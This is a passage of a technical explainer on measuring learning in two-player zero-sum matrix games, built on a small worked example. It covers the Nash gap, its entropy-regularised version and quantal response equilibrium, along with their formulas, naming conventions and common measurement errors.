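# The Nash gap, its entropy-regularised version and quantal response equilibrium as measures of learning in games

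## Zero-sum matrix games and the problem of scoring a learner

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, rock-paper-scissors or two-player poker, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Mathematicians have studied these games since the 1920s, and computer scientists use them to test learning algorithms, which are programs that start out playing badly and adjust from experience. When both players learn at the same time, it is hard to say how well either is doing, because the quality of each player's strategy depends on the other's changing strategy. The usual measure is the Nash gap, which is the total amount the two players could still gain if each changed strategy while the other's strategy stayed fixed. A variant, the entropy-regularised Nash gap, adds a reward for randomness. The pair of strategies at which this variant reaches zero is the quantal response equilibrium.

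### The game and its equilibrium

In a matrix game each player picks one action from a finite list, without seeing the other's pick, and a table gives the payoffs. Write $R_1$ for player 1's table, with a row for each of player 1's actions and a column for each of player 2's. Player 2's table $R_2$ has player 2's actions as the rows, so the zero-sum condition is $R_2=-R_1^\top$, where $\top$ means swapping rows and columns. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, scale all payoffs to lie between −1 and 1. This costs nothing, since multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes nobody's preferences. A very small game that fits the convention is

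$$R_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If both players choose their first action, player 2 pays player 1 one unit. If they choose differently, player 1 pays player 2 one unit. If both choose their second action, neither player pays.

A strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action, and a mixed strategy spreads it over several. If the players use strategies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, player 1's expected payoff is $\pi_1^\top R_1\pi_2$. To choose a strategy, player 1 needs only the payoff vector $R_1\pi_2$, which lists the expected payoff of each of player 1's actions against $\pi_2$. Against an opponent who plays the two actions with equal probability, the payoff vector is (0, −1/2). A best response is any strategy that puts all its probability on the highest entries of the payoff vector, so in this example player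 1's best response is always to play the first action. If two entries tie for the highest, every mixture of those two actions is also a best response.

Suppose both players start on their first action and take turns switching to a best response. Player 2 is losing 1, so it switches to its second action. Now player 1 is losing 1 and switches to its second action too, which brings the payoff to 0. Player 2 can do better by switching back to its first action, and player 1 then switches back too, which returns both players to their starting actions. Player 1's payoffs of 1, −1, 0, −1 would repeat forever.

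A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The loop just described passes through all four pairs of pure strategies, so an equilibrium of this game has to be mixed. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, find such equilibria by equalising payoffs. If a player mixes two actions in equilibrium, both must earn the same, because otherwise the player would gain by moving probability from the worse one to the better one. Let player 2 choose the first action with probability $y$. Player 1's first action then earns $y-(1-y)=2y-1$, and the second earns $-y$. Setting them equal gives $y=1/3$. The method always uses one player's payoffs to find the other player's strategy, so the same calculation with player 2's payoffs gives player 1's probability of choosing the first action, $x=1/3$. Both players therefore use (1/3, 2/3), and player 1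 loses 1/3 of a unit per round on average.

The figure of −1/3 has a second meaning. If player 1 had to commit to a pure strategy in advance, the most that player could be sure of getting is −1, since each row contains a −1. If player 2 had to commit to a pure strategy, the best choice would be the second action, which holds player 1 to at most 0. That leaves a wide gap between −1 and 0, and randomising closes it. Playing (1/3, 2/3) gets player 1 exactly −1/3 whatever player 2 does, and player 2 can hold player 1 to −1/3 in the same way. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928), says that the two guarantees meet in every finite two-player zero-sum game:

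$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\ \pi_1^\top R_1\pi_2 \;=\; v \;=\; \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1}\ \pi_1^\top R_1\pi_2 .$$

The number $v$ is the value of the game. Etessami (2026), in *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem*, gives a short proof that assumes Nash's later theorem that an equilibrium exists. In this proof, $v$ is player 1's payoff at any equilibrium. No action of player 1 earns more than $v$ against player 2's equilibrium strategy, so player 2 can hold player 1 to at most $v$. No action of player 2 pushes player 1 below $v$ against player 1's equilibrium strategy, so player 1 can secure at least $v$. Player 1 can never secure more than the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1, so both sides of the equation equal $v$.

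The argument works for any equilibrium, so every equilibrium of a zero-sum game has the same payoff, and a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when each strategy guarantees its player the value. If a zero-sum game has two equilibria, player 1's strategy from one and player 2's strategy from the other also form an equilibrium.

### Softmax, entropy and KL divergence

Best responses are awkward for a learning algorithm because they jump. If player 2's $y$ is slightly above 1/3, player 1's best response is to play the first action always. If it is slightly below, the best response is never to play it. Many algorithms replace the jump with a softmax, which turns a payoff vector $q$ into a strategy by

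$$\sigma_\tau(q)(a)=\frac{\exp(q(a)/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(q(b)/\tau)} .$$

The positive number $\tau$ is the temperature. For the payoff vector (0, −1/2) from above, the exponentials at $\tau=1$ are 1 and 0.607, so the softmax puts probability 0.622 on the first action. At $\tau=0.1$ it puts 0.993 there. As the temperature falls to zero, the softmax approaches the best response, and as the temperature rises, it approaches the uniform strategy. Some papers use the inverse of the temperature instead. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function* (Gao and Pavel, 2017), for example, uses $\lambda$ for $1/\tau$.

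The softmax is also the exact solution of an optimisation problem, and that problem involves entropy. Shannon entropy, from Claude Shannon's *Mathematical Theory of Communication* of 1948, measures how random a distribution is:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a),$$

with natural logarithms and with $0\log 0$ counted as 0. It is zero only for a pure strategy, and it is largest, at $\log m$, for the uniform strategy on $m$ actions. The equilibrium strategy (1/3, 2/3) has entropy 0.637, not far below the two-action maximum of $\log 2=0.693$.

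Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, define $\sigma_\tau(q)$ as the strategy that maximises expected payoff plus $\tau$ times entropy, which gives the softmax formula. In the example above, with $\tau=1$ and payoff vector (0, −1/2), the pure best response scores 0, since it earns 0 and has no entropy. The uniform strategy scores −0.25 + 0.693 = 0.443, and the softmax strategy scores 0.474, the maximum. The closed form of this maximum is $\tau\log\sum_a\exp(q(a)/\tau)$, which *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) derives from the same principle. Entropy rises infinitely steeply as an action's probability increases from zero, so the maximiser always leaves some probability on every action, however bad the action is.

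The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} .$$

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are equal. *Non-negativity*, in The Book of Statistical Proofs, proves this using only one standard inequality about sums of logarithms. The divergence from the equilibrium strategy (1/3, 2/3) to the uniform strategy is 0.057, which is the entropy of the uniform strategy (0.693) minus that of the equilibrium strategy (0.637), up to rounding. In the opposite direction it is 0.059, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The order of the arguments can matter far more than this. From (1/3, 2/3) to the pure strategy (1, 0) the divergence is infinite, because the pure strategy gives probability zero to an action that the equilibrium uses, but from (1, 0) to (1/3, 2/3) it is $\log 3$,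 about 1.1.

### Why the obvious scores fail

With a single learner in a fixed environment, one plots the reward over time and takes a rising curve as a sign of learning. This doesn't work in games, where, as Chen and colleagues put it, there is in general "no universal optimal policy". If player 2 always plays the first action, player 1 can do the same and collect 1 per round, the best result in the table, but player 1's payoff drops to −1 as soon as player 2 switches. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) rejects the training curve as a measure for this reason. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar complaint about testing against a fixed set of opponents, which can reward brittle agents that have only found those opponents' flaws.

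Beating a particular opponent is a different goal from playing an equilibrium strategy. Etessami asks students whether they would stick to the equilibrium strategy if they were convinced that their opponent was an idiot. In the small game, the case for abandoning it is strong, because against an opponent who always plays the first action, it loses 1/3 per round when another strategy could win 1. But a high payoff against a poor opponent is evidence about both players, and if the opponent is also learning, it may no longer make the same mistakes a thousand rounds later.

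Tournaments are of limited help in scoring a learner. Elo ratings, the chess system that gives each player a single number, imply that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) points out that Elo ratings have no predictive power in cyclic games. If three players always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively, they end a round robin with equal ratings, which imply even odds for matches whose results are certain.

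Even without a cycle, the margin of victory can be a bad guide. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an agent for 100,000 episodes of Leduc poker, a toy version of the card game, using A2C, a common reinforcement learning method. It lost by 0.72 per game to CFR+, an algorithm designed for poker. Against worst-case opponents it would lose 4.78, summed over both seats at the table, slightly more than the 4.74 for an agent that acts at random. The 0.72 comes from one seat, so the comparable worst-case loss is half of 4.78, or 2.39, which is still more than three times the loss to CFR+.

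Worst-case scores can also mislead, as Timbers and colleagues acknowledge, because a strong player and a weak one can receive the same score. For example, a strong chess player who loses to one very clever line is as exploitable as a player who always resigns.

Since every equilibrium has the same payoff, it is tempting to check whether the learners' payoff has settled at the value. In the small game player 1's expected payoff works out to

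$$-\tfrac13+3\left(x-\tfrac13\right)\left(y-\tfrac13\right),$$

which equals −1/3 whenever either player is at 1/3, no matter what the other is doing. If player 2 plays the equilibrium strategy and player 1 always picks the first action, the payoff is exactly the value, yet player 2 could raise the winnings from 1/3 to 1 by switching to the second action. In rock-paper-scissors it can happen with both players wrong: if both always choose rock, each earns 0, which is the value.

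Averaging the payoff over time makes the problem worse. If each player continuously shifts probability in whichever direction raises their own payoff, $x$ changes at the rate $3(y-\tfrac13)$ and $y$ at the rate $-3(x-\tfrac13)$. The pair then moves in a circle around (1/3, 1/3), provided that it starts close enough for the circle to stay within valid probabilities. Over each lap the product in the formula averages to zero, so the average payoff is exactly −1/3 even though the players never get closer to equilibrium.

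Measuring the KL divergence or Euclidean distance to the equilibrium would catch this, but it requires already knowing the equilibrium. In a small matrix game, one can find it by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem with fast solvers. Finding it is a serious problem in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, which has roughly $10^{160}$ decision points. Distance also doesn't measure how much payoff the learners lose through their mistakes. Dividing every payoff in a game by a thousand leaves the learners as far from equilibrium as before, but their mistakes lose them a thousandth as much.

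And there may be no such thing as "the" equilibrium. Karlin and Peres, in an example about hidden information, arrive at a game in which player 1's payoffs are

$$\begin{pmatrix}2.5&2\\2.5&2.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Player 1 should always choose the second row, which gives a payoff of 2.5 in either column. Player 2 is then indifferent between the columns, and every strategy of player 2, pure or mixed, completes an equilibrium. A learner that always plays the first column is therefore as far as possible from the equilibrium in which player 2 always plays the second, even though it has nothing to gain by changing its strategy. Using the distance to the nearest equilibrium fixes this problem but requires knowing the whole set of equilibria.

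Someone scoring a pair of learners therefore needs to know how far they are from equilibrium, in units of payoff, given only their current strategies and the game's payoffs. If the game has many equilibria, they also need to know which one the learners are approaching. In the game with the 2.5s, two algorithms could both reach equilibrium, one with player 2 always choosing the first column and the other with player 2 tossing a coin to choose a column. A score that measures only the distance from equilibrium would be zero for both.

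## Computing the Nash gap and its entropy-regularised version

The Nash gap needs nothing beyond the payoff tables and the two current strategies. For each player, take the most that player could earn against the opponent's current strategy, subtract what the player earns now, and add up the two differences. With $\pi_{-i}$ for the strategy of player $i$'s opponent, Chen and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{NG}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\sum_{i=1,2}\ \max_{\mu_i}\ (\mu_i-\pi_i)^\top R_i\,\pi_{-i},$$

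where $\mu_i$ ranges over all of player $i$'s strategies. Their entropy-regularised Nash gap is the same sum in a game where each player also collects $\tau$ times the entropy of their own strategy:

$$\mathrm{NG}_\tau(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\sum_{i=1,2}\ \max_{\mu_i}\Big\{(\mu_i-\pi_i)^\top R_i\,\pi_{-i}+\tau H(\mu_i)-\tau H(\pi_i)\Big\}.$$

Each player can always keep their current strategy, so no term in either sum is negative. NG is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and NG$_\tau$ is zero exactly when they form a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). A two-player zero-sum matrix game has only one QRE.

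### The plain gap by hand

Take the small game again, with

$$R_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad R_2=-R_1^\top=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose that both players toss a fair coin to choose an action. The payoff vectors are $R_1\pi_2=(0,-\tfrac12)$ and $R_2\pi_1=(0,\tfrac12)$. A best response earns the largest entry of the payoff vector. Player 1 earns −1/4 now and could earn 0. Player 2 earns 1/4 now and could earn 1/2. Each could gain 1/4, and the Nash gap is 1/2.

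The current payoffs, −1/4 and 1/4, cancel in the sum, as they must in any zero-sum game. That leaves a shorter formula:

$$\mathrm{NG}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\max_a\,(R_1\pi_2)(a)+\max_b\,(R_2\pi_1)(b).$$

Here it gives 0 + 1/2. The computation takes two matrix-vector products and two searches for a largest entry, so it is fast even with thousands of actions per player.

The shortcut fails when the players' payoffs don't sum to zero. For example, if every outcome pays both players 1, neither can gain by deviating, but the shortcut gives 2. If the two payoffs always add up to a constant $k$, subtracting $k$ corrects the result. *OpenSpiel* (2019), the paper on a widely used software library for games, includes this correction. In other games, one has to use the definition and subtract each player's current payoff from their best-response payoff.

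The transpose in $R_2=-R_1^\top$ is also easy to forget, and testing on the small game won't catch the mistake because its table is symmetric. The game with the 2.5s from Karlin and Peres is a better test. If player 1 always picks the second row and player 2 always picks the first column, they are at an equilibrium and the gap is 0, but code without the transpose returns 0.5.

With $x$ and $y$ for the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose their first actions, the gap in the small game is

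$$\mathrm{NG}=\max\{2(y-\tfrac13),\,-(y-\tfrac13)\}+\max\{-2(x-\tfrac13),\,x-\tfrac13\}.$$

One part depends only on player 2's strategy and the other only on player 1's. The graph of each is an asymmetric V with its minimum at 1/3. In every zero-sum matrix game, NG likewise splits into two parts, each a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex and piecewise linear in the pair of strategies. *ApproxED* (2023) proves that NG is also convex in some larger families of games, including constant-sum polymatrix games, in which each player uses a single strategy in several two-player games at once.

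Convexity rules out false minima, but the points of the Vs make the gap awkward to minimise directly. The slopes are 1 and 2 however close the players are to equilibrium, so gradient descent with a fixed step size keeps jumping from one side to the other. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) uses a smoother function instead. A player's possible gain is at most $\sqrt2$ times the length of their payoff vector after its average is subtracted from each entry. For player 1 facing a coin-tosser, $(0,-\tfrac12)$ becomes $(\tfrac14,-\tfrac14)$ and the bound is 1/2, twice the true gain. The bound is zero when all of a player's actions pay the same, as they do at the equilibrium of the small game. It stays positive at an equilibrium where the player avoids an action because it pays less, so it can't replace the gap.

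### The regularised gap in two forms

For NG$_\tau$, write $q_i=R_i\pi_{-i}$ for player $i$'s payoff vector. The most that player can get in payoff plus entropy is the log-sum-exp expression from the previous section, so player $i$'s term is

$$\tau\log\sum_a \exp\!\big(q_i(a)/\tau\big)-\pi_i^\top q_i-\tau H(\pi_i).$$

In a zero-sum game the current payoffs $\pi_i^\top q_i$ cancel again:

$$\mathrm{NG}_\tau=\tau\log\sum_a e^{q_1(a)/\tau}+\tau\log\sum_b e^{q_2(b)/\tau}-\tau H(\pi_1)-\tau H(\pi_2).$$

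For the two coin-tossers at $\tau=0.1$, the first two terms are 0.0007 and 0.5007, barely above the largest entries, 0 and 1/2. Subtracting the two entropy terms, each 0.0693, gives a total of 0.363.

Computing this formula directly fails at low temperatures. For example, a payoff of 1 at $\tau=0.001$ requires computing $e^{1000}$, but double-precision numbers overflow at about $e^{709}$. The standard remedy is to subtract the largest payoff $M$ from every payoff before exponentiating and add it back afterwards. The term becomes $M+\tau\log\sum_a e^{(q(a)-M)/\tau}$, in which no exponential exceeds 1.

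The second form is more revealing. Let $\sigma_i=\sigma_\tau(q_i)$ be player $i$'s smoothed best response. Taking logarithms in the softmax formula and rearranging gives

$$q_i(a)=\tau\log\sigma_i(a)+\tau\log\sum_b e^{q_i(b)/\tau}.$$

Put this into $\pi_i^\top q_i$. The probabilities in $\pi_i$ add up to 1, so the log-sum-exp comes out whole and cancels the one at the front of player $i$'s term. What remains is $-\tau\sum_a\pi_i(a)\log\sigma_i(a)-\tau H(\pi_i)$, and writing out the entropy turns it into a KL divergence:

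$$\mathrm{NG}_\tau(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\tau\sum_{i=1,2}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_i\,\big\|\,\sigma_\tau(R_i\pi_{-i})\big).$$

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) derive the same identity in *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization*, but take the largest of the players' terms instead of the sum. The derivation doesn't use the zero-sum condition, so the KL form can be used in games where the shorter log-sum-exp formula can't.

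By the identity, the regularised gap measures how far each player's strategy is from the softmax of that player's own payoff vector. The identity also gives a second way to compute the gap, which is useful for checking code. For the coin-tossers, player 1's smoothed best response is (0.993, 0.007), and the divergence from the uniform strategy to it is 1.814. Player 2's smoothed best response has the two probabilities swapped, so the divergence is the same. The regularised gap is therefore 2 × 0.1 × 1.814 = 0.363, as before.

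The player's actual strategy has to come first in the KL divergence. If the arguments are swapped, the coin-tossers score 0.131, which is obviously wrong, but the exact Nash equilibrium scores 0.012 instead of 0.011, an error that is easy to miss. The swapped version is also infinite whenever a player uses a pure strategy, because the softmax gives every action some probability. The correct version is always finite.

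### Three pairs of strategies

In the QRE of the small game at $\tau=0.1$, player 1 chooses the first action with probability 0.359 and player 2 with probability 0.314. The table compares this QRE with the coin-tossers and the Nash equilibrium.

| Pair of strategies | Player 1, first action | Player 2, first action | NG | NG$_\tau$ at $\tau=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.363 |
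| Nash equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.011 |
| QRE | 0.359 | 0.314 | 0.045 | 0 |

Both scores rank the uniform pair last by a wide margin, but they rank the other two pairs in opposite orders. At the Nash equilibrium each player is indifferent between the two actions, so the regularised game's bonus for randomness makes it best to play each with probability 1/2. The equilibrium strategy (1/3, 2/3) is therefore slightly too predictable for that game. Each player's shortfall is 0.1 times the divergence of 0.057 from (1/3, 2/3) to the uniform strategy, and the two shortfalls sum to 0.011.

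At the QRE, both players lose payoff by sometimes choosing the worse action. Player 1's actions earn −0.372 and −0.314, and player 1 picks the worse one 35.9% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.021. Player 2's actions earn 0.281 and 0.359, and player 2 picks the worse one 31.4% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.025. Before rounding, the two losses sum to the Nash gap of 0.045.

### What a small score implies about distance

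The regularised gap has a property that the plain one lacks, which is strong convexity. A function is $\tau$-strongly convex if it rises above each of its tangents by at least $\tau/2$ times the squared distance from the point of contact. In the log-sum-exp formula for a zero-sum game, the first two terms are convex. The entropy terms supply the strength: the second derivative of $\tau p\log p$ is $\tau/p$, which is at least $\tau$ because a probability is at most 1. NG$_\tau$ is zero at its minimiser, the QRE $\pi^*_\tau$, so

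$$\mathrm{NG}_\tau(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{\tau}{2}\,\|\pi-\pi^*_\tau\|^2,$$

where $\|\pi-\pi^*_\tau\|^2$ adds up the squared differences in all the probabilities of both players. Chen and colleagues use this inequality to turn a bound on the regularised gap into a bound on the distance between the learners' strategies and the QRE. Their lemma proves strong convexity for one player at a time, and there the payoff tables can be anything. For both players together the cancellation matters. Without it the formula contains an extra term, $-\pi_1^\top(R_1+R_2^\top)\pi_2$, which in general is not convex in the pair.

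In practice the inequality is loose. The Nash equilibrium of the small game has a regularised gap of 0.0113, so the inequality puts it within 0.48 of the QRE, but the actual distance is 0.046. The bound is loose because it uses only the curvature from the entropy terms, and at low temperatures most of the curvature comes from the log-sum-exp terms. For instance, the second derivative along $x$ at the QRE is about 20, and the entropy terms contribute 0.4 of that.

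Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, provide the ingredients of a somewhat sharper version. Suppose each player considers switching to their own half of the QRE, with the opponent's strategy fixed. Cen and colleagues show that the two gains from these switches add up to exactly $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the current pair to the QRE. The best possible switches gain at least as much, so

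$$\mathrm{NG}_\tau(\pi)\ \ge\ \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\tau),$$

where the divergence is the sum of the two players' divergences. This implies the squared-distance bound, because a KL divergence is always at least half the square of the total absolute difference between two distributions. (*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) uses the same fact in another guise, as the strong convexity of the entropy regulariser in the 1-norm.) They also prove an upper bound, which for payoffs between −1 and 1 is

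$$\mathrm{NG}_\tau(\pi)\ \le\ \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\tau)+\frac1\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi).$$

For the Nash equilibrium at $\tau=0.1$, the true value is 0.011. The squared-distance lower bound is 0.0001, the KL lower bound is 0.0002 and the upper bound is 0.024. The KL lower bound is twice the squared-distance one, but both are far below the true value.

No such inequality can hold between NG and the distance to one particular Nash equilibrium. In the game with the 2.5s, NG is zero along a line of strategy pairs. If NG shrinks to zero, so does the distance to the set of equilibria, but *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) points out that this alone doesn't imply that the strategies converge to a single equilibrium.

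### Gap, exploitability, NashConv

Papers use half a dozen names for these scores, and the same name can refer to different quantities. Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the amounts that players 1 and 2 could gain by deviating, so NG is $g_1+g_2$. The table gives the common variants for two pairs of strategies in the small game. The first pair is the coin-tossers. In the second, player 1 uses the equilibrium strategy and player 2 always plays the first action, which makes $g_1$ 4/3 and $g_2$ 0.

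| Name | Formula | Both toss a coin | Player 1 at equilibrium, player 2 always first | To get NG, multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash gap, NashConv, duality gap | $g_1+g_2$ | 0.500 | 1.333 | 1 |
| Exploitability, averaged over players | $(g_1+g_2)/2$ | 0.250 | 0.667 | 2 |
| NE-gap, or exploitability as a maximum | $\max(g_1,g_2)$ | 0.250 | 1.333 | between 1 and 2 |

The name "duality gap" comes from optimisation theory. The gap is usually written as $\max_a(R_1\pi_2)(a)-\min_b(R_1^\top\pi_1)(b)$, which equals the sum because player 2's best payoff is minus the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) calls it the "Nash (duality) gap". *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) notes that it lies between 0 and 2 when payoffs are between −1 and 1. In the small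 game, the gap is 2 when both players always play their first action, since player 2 could then go from losing 1 to winning 1 by switching actions.

Papers define exploitability differently. *OpenSpiel* calls the sum NashConv and divides it by the number of players to get exploitability. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses exploitability for the full sum, as does a good part of the recent literature, including Leal (2026), *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, which writes "exploitability (NashConv)". *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* takes the maximum over players. A twofold improvement over an earlier result may therefore reflect only a change of definition. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which tried to reproduce published results on poker games, first had to convert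 them to one convention. Some of the original papers reported exploitability and others NashConv, sometimes in thousandths of a blind (the forced bet in poker) per hand. Where exact figures were missing, the reproduction took them from the published plots.

Exploitability can also be defined for a single strategy. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines the exploitability of player 1's strategy as what a best-responding player 2 would earn against it, minus what player 2 earns at equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, the exploitabilities of the two strategies add up to NG, as $g_1$ and $g_2$ do, but they divide it differently. In the last example of the table, player 1 uses an equilibrium strategy, yet $g_1$ is 4/3 because player 2 is playing badly and player 1 isn't taking advantage. The exploitability of player 1's strategy is 0 and that of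 player 2's is 4/3, which correctly attributes the gap to player 2's strategy. This split is therefore better for identifying the weaker of two learners, but computing it requires the value of the game, whereas computing the sum doesn't.

The definition of an ε-Nash equilibrium varies in the same way. One definition requires that no player can gain more than ε, which allows the sum of the two players' gains to be as large as 2ε. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* requires the sum itself to be at most ε, and so do Cen and colleagues. As Faizal and colleagues observe, this stricter condition, NG ≤ ε, guarantees that neither player can gain more than ε.

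The regularised scores go by several names. Cen and colleagues' regularised duality gap equals NG$_\tau$. The QRE-gap of Sun and colleagues is the larger of the two players' terms, so for two players NG$_\tau$ is between one and two times the QRE-gap. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) also takes maxima, over players and over the states of the game. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) uses a KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus and calls its regularised score "Duality Gap". It states that the score is zero if and only if the players are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium of the regularised game, but this is clear only from the definition of the payoffs some lines earlier.

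Cen and colleagues also use an "optimality gap", the absolute difference between the current regularised payoff and the regularised payoff at the QRE. This gap can be zero when the players are far from equilibrium, and the check on whether the learners' payoff has settled at the value of the game has the same limitation.

A gap depends on which strategies it is computed from. A paper may report the gap of the last strategies the algorithm produced, the smallest gap along the way, or the gap of the strategies averaged over time. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* defines all three. They can differ widely. If the players from the previous section circle around (1/3, 1/3) at a radius of 1/6, their gap always stays between 0.17 and 0.47, but the average of their strategies over a lap is the exact equilibrium, which has a gap of 0. Because NG is convex, the gap of the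 averaged strategies cannot exceed the average of the gaps, so averaging tends to make an algorithm look better. Reporting the gap of the averaged strategies is fine if the user will actually play the averaged strategy.

### Mistakes in measurement

Comparing regularised gaps at different temperatures is probably the easiest mistake to make, because many algorithms lower $\tau$ as they run. The Nash equilibrium of the small game has NG$_\tau$ of 0.113 at $\tau=1$, 0.011 at $\tau=0.1$ and 0.001 at $\tau=0.01$, so a plot of the score during such a run would show a hundredfold improvement even if the players stayed at the equilibrium throughout. The coin-tossers' score rises over the same temperatures, from 0.062 to 0.363 to 0.486, and at $\tau=1$ it is lower, and so better, than the Nash equilibrium's. In a training curve, the mistake shows up as sudden steps when $\tau$ changes. It can be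 avoided by saving the strategies and scoring them all afterwards at a single temperature, or by plotting NG, which doesn't depend on $\tau$.

Reporting NG$_\tau$ as if it were NG is a more serious error. In the small game at $\tau=0.1$, an algorithm can drive NG$_\tau$ down to $10^{-12}$ while the players' possible gains from deviating alone still add up to 0.045. A plot of both scores would show NG levelling off while NG$_\tau$ keeps falling. The difference can be much larger. Sun and colleagues prove that their algorithm brings the QRE-gap to zero in any game with payoffs between 0 and 1, provided that $\tau$ is more than twice the total number of actions. The small game has four actions, so $\tau$ would have to exceed 8. With its payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the QRE at $\tau=8$ has first-action probabilities of 0.507 and 0.492. Its Nash gap in the original units is 0.491,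 compared with 0.500 when both players choose uniformly at random. Sun and colleagues say that their assumptions prevent the QRE from approximating a Nash equilibrium, but a reader who saw only a plot of the gap falling to zero could easily think that the players had learned to play one.

Payoff scale affects both scores. Multiplying all payoffs by 10 multiplies NG by 10, so a gap of 0.05 is hard to interpret without knowing the payoff range. Leal counts an algorithm as converged when the full sum is below 0.02, and tests algorithms on random games whose main payoffs have magnitudes from 0.5 to 3. That cutoff is 4% of the smallest of these magnitudes and 0.7% of the largest. Dividing NG by the payoff range makes results comparable across games.

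For NG$_\tau$, the temperature has to be scaled with the payoffs. Multiplying both by 10 multiplies the score by 10 and leaves the QRE unchanged. Multiplying only the payoffs by 10 moves the QRE as if the temperature had been divided by 10, and the coin-tossers' score rises more than thirteenfold, from 0.363 to 4.86. Learning algorithms can also be sensitive to the scale of the payoffs. Leal found that R-NaD, an algorithm built on this kind of regularisation, converged on only about half of the random games with a fixed step size, but on all of them when the step size was divided by the payoff range.

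The gradient of NG$_\tau$ can also cause numerical problems. The derivative with respect to the probability $\pi_i(a)$ contains the term $\tau\log\pi_i(a)$, which goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero, even though NG$_\tau$ itself stays finite. If both players always choose their first action, NG$_\tau$ at $\tau=0.1$ is 2.000, the same as NG to three decimals, but the gradient is infinite. A program that starts from pure strategies will return infinities, or "not a number" if it doesn't treat $0\log0$ as 0.

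Close to a pure strategy, the entropy term's curvature grows much faster than its slope. In the small game at $\tau=0.1$, as $x$ falls from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$, the term's contribution to the slope along $x$ goes from −0.7 to −1.4, while its contribution to the second derivative goes from 100 to 100,000. Gradient descent needs step sizes of roughly one over the curvature, so a step that works well in the middle will greatly overshoot near the edge.

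Chen and colleagues deal with this by proving that their algorithm keeps every probability above

$$\ell_\tau=\frac{1}{(m-1)e^{2/\tau}+1},$$

where $m$ is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. The curvature is then at most $\tau/\ell_\tau+m^2/\tau$. For two actions at $\tau=0.1$, $\ell_\tau$ is about two billionths and the bound on the curvature is about 49 million, although near the QRE the second derivative along $x$ is only about 20. The proof has to allow for the worst place the strategies might visit.

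A common way to avoid the infinite slope is to write each strategy as a softmax of unrestricted numbers and adjust those numbers instead. However, the gradient with respect to these numbers shrinks almost to zero near a pure strategy, which makes plain gradient descent very slow. Sun and colleagues use the softmax form with the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step to compensate.

In large games, finding the exact best response may take too much computation. Timbers and colleagues instead train a second learner to act as the best response and use its winnings in the formula for NashConv. Their approximate NashConv is a lower bound on the exact value, because a trained opponent can't win more than the best possible one. It can be negative if the trained opponent is bad enough to lose. With exact best responses, a negative gap means there is a bug, unless it is small enough to be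 a rounding error.

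## Finding the pair of strategies with zero regularised gap, and why it is unique

By the KL identity, NG$_\tau$ is zero exactly when each player's strategy equals the smoothed best response to the other's:

$$\pi_1=\sigma_\tau(R_1\pi_2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_2=\sigma_\tau(R_2\pi_1).$$

These two equations define the QRE. A plain gap of zero requires only that each player uses a best response, and a player may have several.

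### Solving the equations in the small game

Each equation needs the answer to the other, and in general there is no closed formula for the solution. With two actions per player, though, the problem reduces to a single unknown. In the small game, player 1's first action earns $3y-1$ more than the second, and player 2's first action earns $1-3x$ more than the second. With two actions the softmax is the logistic function $s(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ of the payoff difference divided by $\tau$, so the equations become

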